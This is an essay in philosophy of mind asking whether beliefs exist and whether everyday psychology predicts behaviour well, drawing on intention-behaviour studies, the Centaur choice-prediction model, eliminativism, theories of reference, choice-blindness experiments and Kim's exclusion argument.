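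Churchland gives most weight to folk psychology's isolation from other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together into one account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no place in it. Churchland sees little prospect of reducing them to anything in that account. Horgan and Woodward agree that a reduction is unlikely but deny that this makes folk psychology false. They appeal to Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a neural event, even though no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of neural event. The host's belief could then be an event in his brain that causes him to go to the airport, even if neuroscientists never find anything that all such beliefs have in common. This blocks Churchland's inference because it shows that beliefs could exist without a reduction, but it isn't evidence that they do exist.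 The dispute also doesn't affect how reliably we can predict that the host will arrive.

Churchland makes a passing remark that threatens the premise more. He suspects that folk psychology owes its success partly to "selective application and forced interpretation on our part". On this view, we use it where it works, and when it fails we revise our view of what the other person believed. If the host hadn't come to the airport, the person who overheard the call might have said that he must have forgotten, and still felt that she understood him. Testing Churchland's suspicion requires recording predictions in advance and then counting how many come true.

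### Measuring intentions and behaviour

Psychologists have tested a simplified version of part of everyday psychology, called the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen developed from earlier work with Martin Fishbein. According to the theory, people form intentions based on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they think they have over it. They then tend to do what they intend. Researchers measure these factors and people's intentions with questionnaires, then compare the answers with what people do. The theory leaves out most of what a friend would know about a person.

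The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the difference between people's behaviour the questionnaire accounts for. It would be 100% if the answers predicted everyone's behaviour exactly and 0% if they predicted it no better than assuming that everyone behaves like the average person. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 independent studies published up to the end of 1997. The theory explained 39% of the variance in intentions and 27% in behaviour.

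Armitage and Conner found that the theory of planned behaviour explained 31% of the variance in behaviour when participants reported their own behaviour, but only 21% when researchers observed the behaviour or measured it objectively. A person who has told a researcher that she means to go running may not like to admit later that she didn't. Some of the 31% is therefore probably due to people matching their later reports to their stated intentions, and the 21% is a better guide to how well intentions predict what people do.

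Later results are similar. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a meta-analysis of 109 samples with 47,548 people in total, reports a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, so intentions account for about 17% of the variance in exercise. Results varied between samples far more than chance would explain, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular group. *The Best Laid Plans* reports that intentions usually account for 20% to 40% of the variance in behaviour, and that a substantial minority of people don't act on their intentions.

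The delay between question and action also affects how well answers predict behaviour. In a study of teenage drinking, *Do theory of planned behaviour constructs change during adolescent alcohol use onset?*, the theory explained 72% of the variance when researchers measured everything at once. It explained 30% when they used earlier answers to predict later drinking, and 16% over a longer interval. The 72% is suspect, since the model fitted the data poorly and the questions may have overlapped. But if teenagers have beliefs and desires, we should expect some decline, because they will change their minds and their older answers will become a poorer guide to what they do.

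These figures seem to fall far short of the reliability Fodor claims. Suppose half the people in a group intend to exercise and half of the group actually do. If the correlation between intention and behaviour is 0.41, someone who used people's intentions to predict who would exercise would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People would stop making appointments if they were kept only 71% of the time.

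But predictions based on intentions can be very accurate even when intentions explain a low share of the variance in behaviour. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 980 intend to come to work on Monday. Of these, 970 come and ten are ill or oversleep. Of the twenty who intend to stay away, ten come. If we predict that everyone will do as they intend, we are right about 980 people, or 98%. Yet intentions explain only about 24% of the variance in attendance, roughly what Armitage and Conner found. Because nearly everyone comes, attendance varies very little, and a few exceptions have a large effect on the share explained.

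A manager who knows nothing about anyone's intentions and simply predicts that all 1,000 people will come is also right about 980 of them, so this level of accuracy is not by itself good evidence for Fodor's view. Near-certain predictions are common in everyday life, but many would be just as accurate if nobody had ever thought about what other people believe or want.

A fairer test would compare predictions based on beliefs and desires with the best predictions someone could make without considering them. The airport prediction does well on this test because nobody could have made it without knowing about the call. Researchers seldom test such predictions, presumably because few people would fund a study of whether friends who arrange lunch turn up.

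Studies of how well intentions predict behaviour tend to look at exercise, drinking and other things that people find hard to do or to stop doing. According to *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, Ajzen expected intentions to predict behaviour better when people have a good deal of control over it. A host who intends to collect a guest from the airport can drive there if he chooses to, and the guest will be waiting for him. A man who resolves to exercise more has to keep choosing it for months, and perhaps nobody will know if he gives up.

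The premise that everyday psychology predicts behaviour well therefore needs qualifying. People are extremely good at predicting some actions, especially single actions that are within the other person's power and that somebody expects. They are much less good at predicting whether someone will keep a resolution. Even the good predictions establish only a correlation between what people intend and what they do. Experiments that change people's intentions are needed to show that intentions affect behaviour.

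### Knowing a theory, trying it on, knowing the rules

How people make accurate predictions is a further question. In *Commonsense Psychology*, Gall (2014) collects philosophers' definitions of folk psychology. Some describe a body of knowledge that people consult, and others describe an ability that they exercise. A person can have one without the other, for example by knowing how to change the oil in a car but lacking the skill to do it, or by throwing a curveball without being able to say how.

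If folk psychology is a body of knowledge, people predict behaviour by applying something like a theory. The eavesdropper knows that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, so she works out what the host believes and wants, and infers what the host will do. She need not do this consciously, just as a speaker need not recite the rules of grammar. If the predictions are right, that is at least some evidence that the theory is right, and Fodor's argument depends on this link.

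The chief alternative is simulation. Gall quotes Robert Gordon, one of its originators, who describes folk psychology as "just the capacity for practical reasoning" combined with pretend play. The eavesdropper imagines that she has promised to meet a plane at three, decides what she would do, and expects the host to do the same. She needs no general knowledge about how decisions work, because she can use her own mind as an example.

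Alvin Goldman supported simulation theory with a question that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had put to people about two travellers. Both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, the other that his was late and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone says that the second man will be more upset. They probably imagined themselves in his place, since it is hard to believe that they all had a generalisation ready about near misses and airports.

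Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied with a case where people predict badly. The psychologist Ellen Langer had found that people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money to sell it as people who were handed one. Stich and Nichols thought that most people who hear about the experiment don't expect this result. If they were using their own minds as a model, the model should have the same quirk and they should predict correctly. A defender of simulation can say that these people failed to imagine the situation properly. That may be true, but it makes simulation about as hard to refute as the view that people use an unconscious theory. It seems likely enough that people use both.

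If people predict others by simulating them, their success may not be evidence that their views about how minds work are true. The eavesdropper could predict the host accurately because they are alike, even if everything she would say about how minds work is false. But she still has to know what to pretend. If she has heard that the plane is running an hour late and the host hasn't, she must pretend that it lands at three, as he believes. So on most accounts, simulating someone still involves taking their beliefs into account, even when it doesn't involve a theory of belief.

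We can often predict behaviour from habits, roles and norms alone. Passengers expect a bus driver to stop at the next stop, and customers expect a waiter to bring the bill, without thinking about what the driver or waiter believes. We could predict much of what people do in a day from timetables and local customs. Many of the successful predictions that Fodor says we fail to notice must be of this kind.

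A timetable is usually enough to predict which road a bus driver will take, but not when a river has flooded the road ahead. If she has heard about the flood, she will probably turn off before she reaches it, and if she hasn't, she will drive up to the water and stop. To predict which, we need to know what she believes about the road. Attributing beliefs may therefore account for a fairly small share of our successful predictions, but that share includes the ones that are hardest to make in any other way.

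Dennett distinguishes the craft of predicting people from the doctrine people recite about it, which he calls an ideology. An example from Churchland shows how a craft can succeed without much help from its doctrine, although he uses it for another purpose. Alchemists could produce and control a fair number of changes in metals, but he thinks they owed this mostly to tricks they learned as apprentices. Their theory of spirits tended to follow the practice rather than guide it.

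Posłajko uses the distinction to argue that Fodor's explanation of the success, that people rely on a theory, is only one among many. Horowitz answers with a dilemma. If ascribing beliefs is the same as using the theory, then anyone who predicts by ascribing beliefs has used it. If the theory includes something more, the extra part isn't needed for the predictions. Either way, he says, ascribing beliefs is responsible for the success.

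I think Horowitz is right about the bus driver who has heard of the flood, and about the airport. But he assumes too much if he means our success at predicting behaviour in general, since so much of it depends on timetables and manners. Posłajko's point holds for those cases, and he doesn't need the idea of a misleading ideology to make it. But he also wants folk psychology to describe the mind's internal structure accurately before its success can count in favour of realism about beliefs. Horowitz objects that folk psychology was never meant to describe the mind's mechanisms, and that it can reveal something about them without describing them. His objection seems fair, because a passenger who can tell when a driver knows about a flood has learned something about the driver, even if she doesn't know how brains store information about roads.

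### A model that predicts choices

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described a computer model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a very large amount of text, and trained it further on records of psychology experiments. The records covered more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out in ordinary language. Given the instructions for an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each choice the participant might make next, without having to produce a description of what the participant believes.

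Binz and colleagues tested the model on participants whose choices it hadn't seen. In nearly every experiment, it predicted their choices better than both the original Llama and the models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, when they offered three options where the training data had only two, and when they gave it logical reasoning problems, which the training data didn't include.

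Critics have questioned how humanlike Centaur is. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of digits far longer than any ordinary person can. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, and found that Centaur often still answered as though it had been given the original instructions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour drifted away from people's when it had to generate a whole series of choices itself. This matters for judging its predictions, because a model given a person's earlier choices can predict the next one with little insight. For example, someone who has pressed the left-hand button nine times running will probably press it again.

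Even if all these criticisms failed, Centaur wouldn't show that folk psychology predicts badly. Like dictation software, it does count against Fodor's claim that we have no alternative to folk psychology, but only for choices between a few options in a laboratory. It may not be much of an alternative, because Llama learned from text in which people constantly explain each other by what they believe and want, and it may have absorbed a good deal of folk psychology from that text.

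A better test would be to give such a model a transcript of the telephone call and ask where the host will be on Thursday. Then change the transcript so that the traveller says three and the host, on a bad line, repeats it back as four before the traveller hangs up. A model that still predicted he would arrive at three would have learned only that people keep appointments. If it predicted four, and did as well with other mistakes, it would be tracking when the host thinks the plane lands, even if it never output the word "believes".

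## Eliminative materialism and what introspection can show

If folk psychology turned out to be a bad theory of the mind, it would not immediately follow that beliefs don't exist. People were badly wrong about whales for centuries, but whales still existed. Eliminative materialists think belief is different, because they hold that the mind is nothing more than what happens in the brain, and that nothing in the brain is enough like a belief to count as one. If they are right, no one has ever driven to the airport because they believed a plane was landing, and no juror has ever worked out what a defendant intended.

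James Cornman coined the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, though C. D. Broad had described and rejected the idea in 1925. Philosophers debated it mainly as a claim about sensations in the 1960s, and since the 1980s mainly as a claim about propositional attitudes. Few have accepted it outright. William Lycan, an opponent, says that Paul and Patricia Churchland and, "in some moods", Stephen Stich endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

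### From a false theory to an empty word

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, break the eliminativist's argument into steps. By then Stich had given it up.

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" and "desire" are among its theoretical terms.
2. The theory is false, and radically misleading about what causes behaviour.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory specifies, so the central terms of a radically misleading theory refer to nothing.
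4. Therefore "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it.
6. Therefore there are no beliefs.

Some philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory, for instance because they think that people predict one another by simulation. Eliminativists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can argue just that people's concept of belief sets some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Similarly, we can say that there are no cherubs if we have the idea of a cherub, even without a theory of cherubs.

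Churchland argues that folk psychology is radically false because it explains too little, has stopped improving and doesn't fit with the other sciences. Some eliminativists add that in certain network models of memory, no separate part of the network stores any one belief. The Churchlands also point to folk physics, folk biology and folk accounts of disease, which all proved badly mistaken. They argue that the mind is harder to understand than any of those subjects, so it would be surprising if folk psychology were right.

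A folk theory can be wrong about how things behave and still be right that they exist. Many people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, when in fact it goes straight, but they are not wrong that there is a ball. An eliminativist could reply that people can see balls, and that a belief is more like the force they imagine the ball picked up in the tube, which doesn't exist. The eliminativist may be right, but since folk physics includes both real things and imaginary ones, the mistakes in a folk theory aren't enough to show whether beliefs are more like the ball or the force.

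### Light and demons

The argument depends on a distinction Steven Savitt drew in 1974 between ontologically conservative and ontologically radical changes of theory. In a conservative change, people replace a theory but keep the things it was about. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, for example, but they did not conclude that light doesn't exist. In a radical change, people reject the things along with the theory. People once explained some strange behaviour by demons. Doctors now explain it by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders, and since nothing in their explanations resembles a malevolent spirit, we say that demons never existed.

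Early eliminativists blurred the difference between denying that mental states exist and identifying them with brain states. Richard Rorty wrote in 1965 as though sensations did not exist, and also as though they were nothing but brain processes. Cornman took him to mean that talk of sensations refers to brain states in the way that talk of Zeus's thunderbolts refers to electrical discharges. But anyone who says that pains are brain processes accepts that there are pains, and Lycan and George Pappas insisted in 1972 that an eliminativist can't hold both positions. W. V. O. Quine had asked in 1960 whether a physicalist rejects mental states or gives a theory of them, and suggested that the distinction was unreal.

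The example of Zeus's thunderbolts shows why he might have thought so. Storms produce bright, loud and dangerous flashes, but no god throws them. Two people could agree about everything that happens in the sky, yet one might say that thunderbolts turned out to be electrical and the other that there are no thunderbolts, only lightning.

Findings about the brain could lead us either to revise our idea of beliefs or to deny that they exist. Suppose neuroscientists find that hearing the arrival time causes a lasting change in the host's brain, which later helps to get him into the car. The change involves millions of cells, has nothing like a grammar, and affects what he says rather differently from what he does. Most of us would say that beliefs had turned out stranger than we thought, as light did. Now suppose they find no such change. Instead, a string of prompts takes him to the airport,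 such as a note on the fridge and his wife asking for the car keys. Each prompt sets off the next movement without adding to any record of when the plane lands. We would then be tempted to say that he never had the belief.

The findings could also fall anywhere in between. John Bickle, who is sympathetic to eliminativism, points out that scientists often heavily rework a flawed theory's ideas and drop only some of them. Philosophers call the expectation that folk psychology will be revised in this way revisionary materialism. With Savitt's distinction we can say what eliminativists have to show, but not how bad the mismatch between theory and findings must be before we say that a thing doesn't exist. Eliminativists and their opponents both looked for the answer in theories of how words refer.

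### What the word "belief" refers to

The argument that "belief" refers to nothing because the everyday theory of beliefs is false relies on the description theory of reference. On this theory, a term refers to whatever fits most of what its users say about it. So if nothing fits most of what people say about beliefs, "belief" refers to nothing.

Lycan saw that the step fails on the rival causal-historical theory, due mainly to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, someone introduces a word while in suitable contact with a thing, others pick up the word from earlier users, and it keeps referring to that thing however wrong they are about it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates the difference with an example in which the biblical story of Jonah grew from the duller exploits of a man who never went near a great fish, and by coincidence somebody else did survive for three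 days inside one. "Jonah" refers to the survivor on the description theory, but to the man the tall tales were about on the causal-historical theory. Philosophers' intuitions favour the second answer.

Lycan thought that "belief" might work in the same way. He expected it to refer to some information-bearing inner state that only a mature psychology would reveal, and that might have only a few of the properties common sense gives to beliefs. He was willing to give up large parts of folk psychology and say that beliefs exist but we had been wrong about them. So two philosophers could agree that folk psychology is radically false but disagree about whether beliefs exist, only because they disagree about reference.

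Taken strictly, each theory has implausible consequences. If a few errors are enough to make a word refer to nothing, then there are no beliefs, but there is hardly anything else either, since every theory we now accept probably contains errors. If a causal connection is enough for a word to refer, it is hard to see why phlogiston doesn't exist. Philip Kitcher has pointed out that chemists' talk of phlogiston had many causal connections with oxygen. On that view, perhaps phlogiston is oxygen, and the chemists were wrong about a lot of things. In a 1990 paper, Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon suggested that the right theory must lie somewhere in between.

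A year later Stich thought that no theory of reference was the right one for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, so presumably they are trying to describe an unspoken theory that guides those intuitions. Stich saw no reason to expect this unspoken theory to cover every case, and he proposed a test. People take a theory they accept, pick one of its central terms, and imagine scientists overturning the theory's claims one after another. At each step, they ask whether the term, as used in the old theory, refers to anything. In Stich's experience, most people who try this find that they often have no clear intuition once the theory is seriously mistaken. If he is right, the worse folk psychology proves to be, the less there is any fact about whether "belief" refers, and the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false. He admitted that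 a persuasive defence would take more data than he had.

Intuitions about reference may also differ between groups. Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues gave versions of this case to Americans and to Chinese students in Hong Kong, and asked whom a speaker is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel" and his only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. Stich reports in *Replies to Critics* that most of the Americans said Gödel, which fits the causal-historical theory, while most of the Hong Kong participants said Schmidt, which fits the description theory. He cautions that this is only one study.

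Bishop and Stich have a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on anybody's intuitions. To draw a conclusion about whether beliefs exist from what the word "belief" refers to, both sides need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Nobody disputes this principle, because a relation that broke it wouldn't be reference. But the eliminativist and Lycan use "reference" for two different relations. "Belief" refers to something under Lycan's relation and to nothing under the eliminativist's, so at most one of the relations can satisfy the principle, and neither side has given any reason to think that theirs does. Similarly, a historian can establish that causal chains run from old uses of "phlogiston" to oxygen, but that doesn't settle whether phlogiston exists.

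This removes both Lycan's argument that beliefs exist and the eliminativist's argument that they don't. Stich came to think that no question about what exists depends in any interesting way on finding the correct theory of reference. He notes that he can run through the whole argument silently, asking himself whether beliefs would still exist if folk psychology were badly wrong. An account of how spoken and written words refer would not help him answer.

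The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the further claim that we should stop distinguishing words that refer from words that don't. People also have conflicting intuitions about causes and persons, and nobody proposes abandoning those concepts. Nor do we need an agreed theory of reference to say that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing. That seems right, but it helps eliminativists only if what neuroscientists find is as different from a belief as Tourette's syndrome is from a demon. In less extreme cases, we can list what people got right and wrong about beliefs, and there may be nothing further to discover.

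Lycan also has an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of reference. He borrows it from G. E. Moore, who responded to philosophers denying the existence of material objects by pointing out that he had hands. If an argument is valid, we can accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises, and Moore thought it absurd to be surer of a metaphysician's premise than of his own hands. Lycan is likewise surer that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa than he could be of any philosophical premise. He accepts that scientists can overturn common sense, as astronomers did when they showed that the earth moves. But he thinks no finding about the brain can establish by itself that nobody has ever believed anything. An eliminativist also needs a philosophical principle that connects the finding to the non-existence of beliefs.

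The Churchlands usually answer appeals to common sense by saying that alchemy and witchcraft were once common sense too. Lycan replies that they never were in Moore's sense, which covers only the sort of thing every normal person believes every day, such as that the sun is shining. It is less clear how much his argument protects, because he compares belief to the solidity of a boulder. Physicists discovered that a boulder is nearly all empty space, but it is still hard, and anyone who splits it open finds more boulder inside. It is therefore solid in an everyday sense but not in a deeper one. Lycan allows that scientists might force us to distinguish two such senses of "believe", though he thinks no eliminativist has yet given us reason to. In that case, people would still have beliefs in the everyday sense, but perhaps not in a sense that would satisfy Fodor.

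### Categories unfit for science

Other arguments that philosophers call eliminativist conclude only that a mental category is a poor one for psychologists to use. The category might still have members, as the category of weeds does.

Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is a category of this kind. He thinks the word covers three sorts of state. Affect programs, such as fear and anger, are automatic reactions to particular conditions and have an evolutionary basis. Higher cognitive emotions, such as jealousy and shame, are less automatic and respond to a wider range of thoughts. Socially constructed emotions depend heavily on a person's culture. Griffiths thinks very different mechanisms almost certainly produce the three sorts. If so, a psychologist who discovers something about fear has little reason to expect the same of shame, and would do better to classify the states by their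 mechanisms.

Machery made a similar case about concepts in 2008. Someone thinking about dogs might draw on a summary of what dogs are typically like (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars), or a theory that explains why dogs are as they are. Machery thinks these have too little in common for "concept" to be a useful scientific term, and that psychologists should study each under its own name.

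Many philosophers think this standard is too strict. Memory and inference are also mixed categories, and hardly anyone wants psychologists to stop using them. But even if Griffiths and Machery are right, people still feel afraid and still store information about dogs. Ramsey therefore prefers to call their proposals kind dissolution. When doctors stopped using the word "consumption", they didn't decide that patients diagnosed with it had never been ill, since the word had referred all along to what we now call tuberculosis. *Method Before Ontology* disagrees, and reads these proposals as more than conservative changes of category. On either reading, it would take a further argument to conclude that there are no emotions.

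Stich's best-known attack on belief was also of this kind, although he subtitled his 1983 book *The Case Against Belief*. One of his examples was Mrs T, based on a real patient. As a young woman, she was deeply shocked when President McKinley was assassinated in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still answer "He was assassinated" when asked what had happened to McKinley, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself was dead. Stich thought we would no longer ordinarily say she believed that McKinley was assassinated, because we attribute beliefs partly by how similar a person's other beliefs are to our own. He concluded that such attributions are too vague, and depend too much on who makes them, to be useful in science. As Stich (2011) explains in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, it does not follow that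 beliefs don't exist.

Stich has since doubted even the modest conclusion. He admits he assumed, rather naively, that all serious psychology would gradually turn into theories of computation, which has not happened. Psychologists who study how people form judgements, or how children come to understand other minds, constantly refer to beliefs and desires, and their fields are flourishing. This puzzles him, because he still thinks he was more or less right about how people attribute beliefs. He finds a possible solution in the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith. Scientists in many fields use simplified models without settling exactly which features match the real thing, and a loose notion of belief may be no more harmful in psychology. Stich adds that these psychologists could be using a technical notion of content that only resembles the everyday one, though he thinks this unlikely.

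### Asserting that there are no beliefs

Critics since Broad have charged that eliminativism refutes itself. An eliminativist who says "There are no beliefs" is making an assertion, and critics commonly argue that one must believe what one asserts. If so, she has at least one belief, and what she said is false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" doesn't contradict itself, and it would be true in a universe that contained only rocks. Critics object that an eliminativist refutes herself by asserting it, because assertion requires belief. But that rule is part of the folk psychology that she rejects. She thinks that people assert things, and do everything else, without having beliefs, so a critic who relies on the rule has assumed that she is wrong. Churchland compares the objection to a defence of vital spirit, the substance that people once thought made things alive. A believer in vital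 spirit could argue that anyone who denies its existence would have to be dead for the denial to be true, and that the denial can therefore be dismissed.

This is a good answer to the charge of self-refutation, and even Lycan, who rejects eliminativism, calls the self-refutation argument hopeless. But while biologists could eventually explain life without appealing to vital spirit, eliminativists still have to explain what an assertion is, and how it differs from talking in one's sleep, without mentioning what the speaker believes or intends. Until they do, we have a reason to doubt them, but no proof that they are contradicting themselves.

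Paul Boghossian directs a more careful version of this argument at philosophers who reject beliefs because they think mental states have no content. He argues that their reasons count equally against the content of sentences. If sentences have no content, then presumably none of them is true or false, and these philosophers can't consistently say that sentences attributing content are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that Boghossian assumes a theory of meaning based on the conditions under which sentences are true, which many eliminativists would reject. Those eliminativists would need another theory, and Devitt and Rey think the difficulty of constructing one makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. Horowitz, who believes that nothing has content, needs such a theory. A philosopher who gives up beliefs but thinks the brain represents the world in some other way can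 avoid the problem.

### Knowing one's own mind

The host doesn't seem to need a theory to find out what he thinks about the plane. If his wife asks when it lands, he says "three" without first observing his own behaviour. Many people would say they know they have beliefs because they are aware of having them, and that no argument about theories could be more convincing than this awareness.

The Churchlands answer that what people notice in themselves depends on the concepts they bring to it. People who believed in demons reported seeing them, and astronomers who believed in celestial spheres thought they could see them. People could likewise seem to notice beliefs in themselves even if beliefs do not exist. In Sellars's story, Jones's neighbours came to report their thoughts directly, but in words from his theory. If the theory had been false, their reports could have been false but just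 as immediate.

The immediacy of an introspective report doesn't guarantee that it is true. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of some of these reports, and Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an influential review of the evidence in 1977. In one of their own experiments, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all said that it hadn't. Since position did affect the choices overall, at least some of these shoppers must have been wrong about their own choices.

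A particular shopper's stated reason is hard to check because nobody else knows the true one. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pictures of two women's faces, asked which they found more attractive, then presented the chosen face again and asked for their reasons. On some trials the experimenter swapped the pictures by sleight of hand, so that participants saw the face they had just rejected. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported the swap on only 13% of these trials. In most cases they accepted the face as their own choice and explained why they had preferred it. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

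*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes these explanations as confabulated, meaning that people made them up without intending to deceive. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference in certainty, emotion or detail between what people said about exchanged faces and what they said about faces they had chosen.

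The 13% figure may understate how often people notice the exchange. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes a later experiment with 87 adolescents. Only about 10% detected the exchange at the time, but 55% to 58% counted as having detected it when the researchers asked afterwards. In tests with toys and erasers, 31% to 65% of children detected it at the time. Some of the adolescents may have noticed but been too polite or unsure to speak up, and others may have decided that they had noticed only after someone suggested it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from pupil measurements and behaviour that some detection is covert.

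Even if half the participants noticed the swap, the others gave reasons that can't have been why they chose as they did. Someone who picked one face but says she picked the other for its smile isn't reporting the cause of her choice. She also seems unable to tell from how the explanation strikes her that she made it up. A sincere and detailed explanation of one's own choice is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. This counts against anyone who argues that beliefs cause behaviour on the grounds that they can observe their own beliefs doing so.

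These findings fall well short of showing that there are no beliefs. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they had picked. We describe the people with the photographs by saying that they falsely believed they had chosen the face in front of them, and that this belief led them to invent reasons. The experiments don't provide a replacement for that description, though an eliminativist will say that it is only the folk description and that neuroscientists will replace it.

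Some later results concern people's attitudes as well as their explanations. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* mentions experiments in which false feedback changed people's preferences, and others in which people reversed moral attitudes they had announced moments before. Someone who agrees with a moral principle and then defends its opposite as her own view may have forgotten her attitude, changed it, or had no settled attitude until somebody asked. The last possibility poses a difficulty for intentional realists, who hold that attitudes have definite contents. But it is harder to apply to beliefs like the host's. If his wife told him he had said the plane was landing at midnight, he would almost certainly correct her.

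### Conscious experience

A traveller whose ears hurt as her plane descends may be wrong about the cause, but it is hard to see how she could be wrong that they hurt. We assume that people can't be mistaken about being in pain, and also that pain is awful by nature. Dennett argued in 1978 that these assumptions conflict when patients on morphine report that they are in excruciating pain and that it isn't unpleasant. Either the patients are mistaken about being in pain, or pain need not be awful. Dennett suggested that our concept of pain is so defective that it picks out nothing real. We could also give up one of the two assumptions and still accept that pain is real, as physicists revised their idea of light without denying that light exists.

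Keith Frankish (2016) defends illusionism, the view that no experience has phenomenal properties. These are the qualities philosophers have in mind when they talk about what it is like to have an experience, and illusionists find them very hard to fit into a physical world. On their view, something real happens in the traveller when her ears hurt. Introspection detects it but misrepresents it as having a phenomenal quality, much as a straight stick looks bent in water.

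John Searle had already stated the obvious objection in 1997: "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". The straight stick still looks bent, and its looking bent is an experience. If the traveller's ears seem to her to hurt, then they do hurt, because an apparent pain is a real pain.

Frankish's answer depends on what "seem" means. If saying that the traveller's ears seem to hurt means that she has an experience with a painful quality, it assumes what he denies. He takes it to mean that she represents herself as having such an experience, and a representation can be false. It also need not be painful itself, just as a sentence about a green field need not be written in green ink. A critic may reply that her state does not merely describe a pain, because it feels like one. Frankish has to deny this too, so he is asking her to distrust introspection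 where it seems hardest to doubt. The choice-blindness experiments give his view little support, since someone who can't say why she chose a face could still be right about how it looked to her.

One can deny phenomenal properties without denying beliefs. If anything, illusionists need something like beliefs. An illusion is a misrepresentation, so the traveller has to be in a state that represents her experience as having a quality it lacks. A state that can be false in this way has content, as beliefs do. If Horowitz is right that nothing has content, then nobody can explain away the traveller's pain as an illusion, because no state could misrepresent her experience.

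The causal role that functionalists assign to belief doesn't require any particular feeling either. The host still believes that the plane lands at three while he is asleep, when there is presumably nothing it is like for him to believe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers claim that conscious thoughts have a feel of their own. If the host's thoughts about the plane on Thursday have such a feel, Frankish will call it an illusion, but the host's belief will still lead him to leave by two.

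Illusionism would imply that nobody believes anything if only conscious beings could have beliefs and consciousness required phenomenal properties. Andy Clark has held that a genuine believer must have a conscious mental life, as Stich reports in *Do True Believers Exist?*, and Searle has claimed that mental states must be at least potentially conscious. If they mean consciousness with phenomenal properties, an illusionist cannot agree with them and still hold that people have beliefs. But she can reply that people are conscious in another sense, because they are awake, take in what happens around them and can say what they think. She can add that the host needs no more than this to believe that a plane lands at three.

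## Whether the content of a belief causes behaviour

Suppose the eliminativists are wrong, and the host has a brain state that counts as believing the plane lands at three. That state could still cause him to go to the airport for reasons that have nothing to do with what it is about. Fred Dretske compared this possibility to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had been singing nonsense. Dretske wanted to show that beliefs are different. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he says most materialists think that what a state means "won't help explain" what it does.

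Philosophers used to ask how an immaterial soul could move a body. Few now believe in such souls, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, philosophers instead ask how a mental property could be relevant to what a body does. Some doubt that it could, because brain states seem to be enough to move the body. Others doubt it because the content of a belief depends partly on things outside the believer, which can't directly move his arm.

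### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument needs only a few assumptions. When the host turns the key in his car, an earlier state of his brain was sufficient to make his hand move. Believing that the plane lands at three isn't the same property as being in that brain state, since the traveller can share the belief without sharing the state. And an event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in rare cases, such as when two assassins' bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment. It would be absurd to think that every action is caused twice over in this way. So the brain state makes the hand move, and the property of believing that the plane lands at three plays no part in causing the movement.

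The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* says that Kim's target is the currently dominant view of mental causation, that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause. Anyone who thinks that different brains can realise the same belief is likely to hold this view. Davidson's view that the host's belief is an event in his brain doesn't help much. Kim can agree that the event moves the hand and still ask whether it does so because it is a belief or because certain cells are firing. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley 2002) quotes him as saying that the problem arises from "the very notion of causal explanation". He denied that it depends on any elaborate metaphysics.

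Kim thought that philosophers should give up the claim that beliefs are distinct from their physical realisers, rather than conclude that beliefs cause nothing. By 2005 he held that beliefs, though perhaps not sensations, can be reduced to brain states. On this view, for the host to believe something is just for him to be in whichever of his brain states plays the right role, so the belief causes whatever that brain state causes. But the traveller's belief is a different brain state, so the two beliefs may have little in common as causes, and a science of belief would have less to generalise about.

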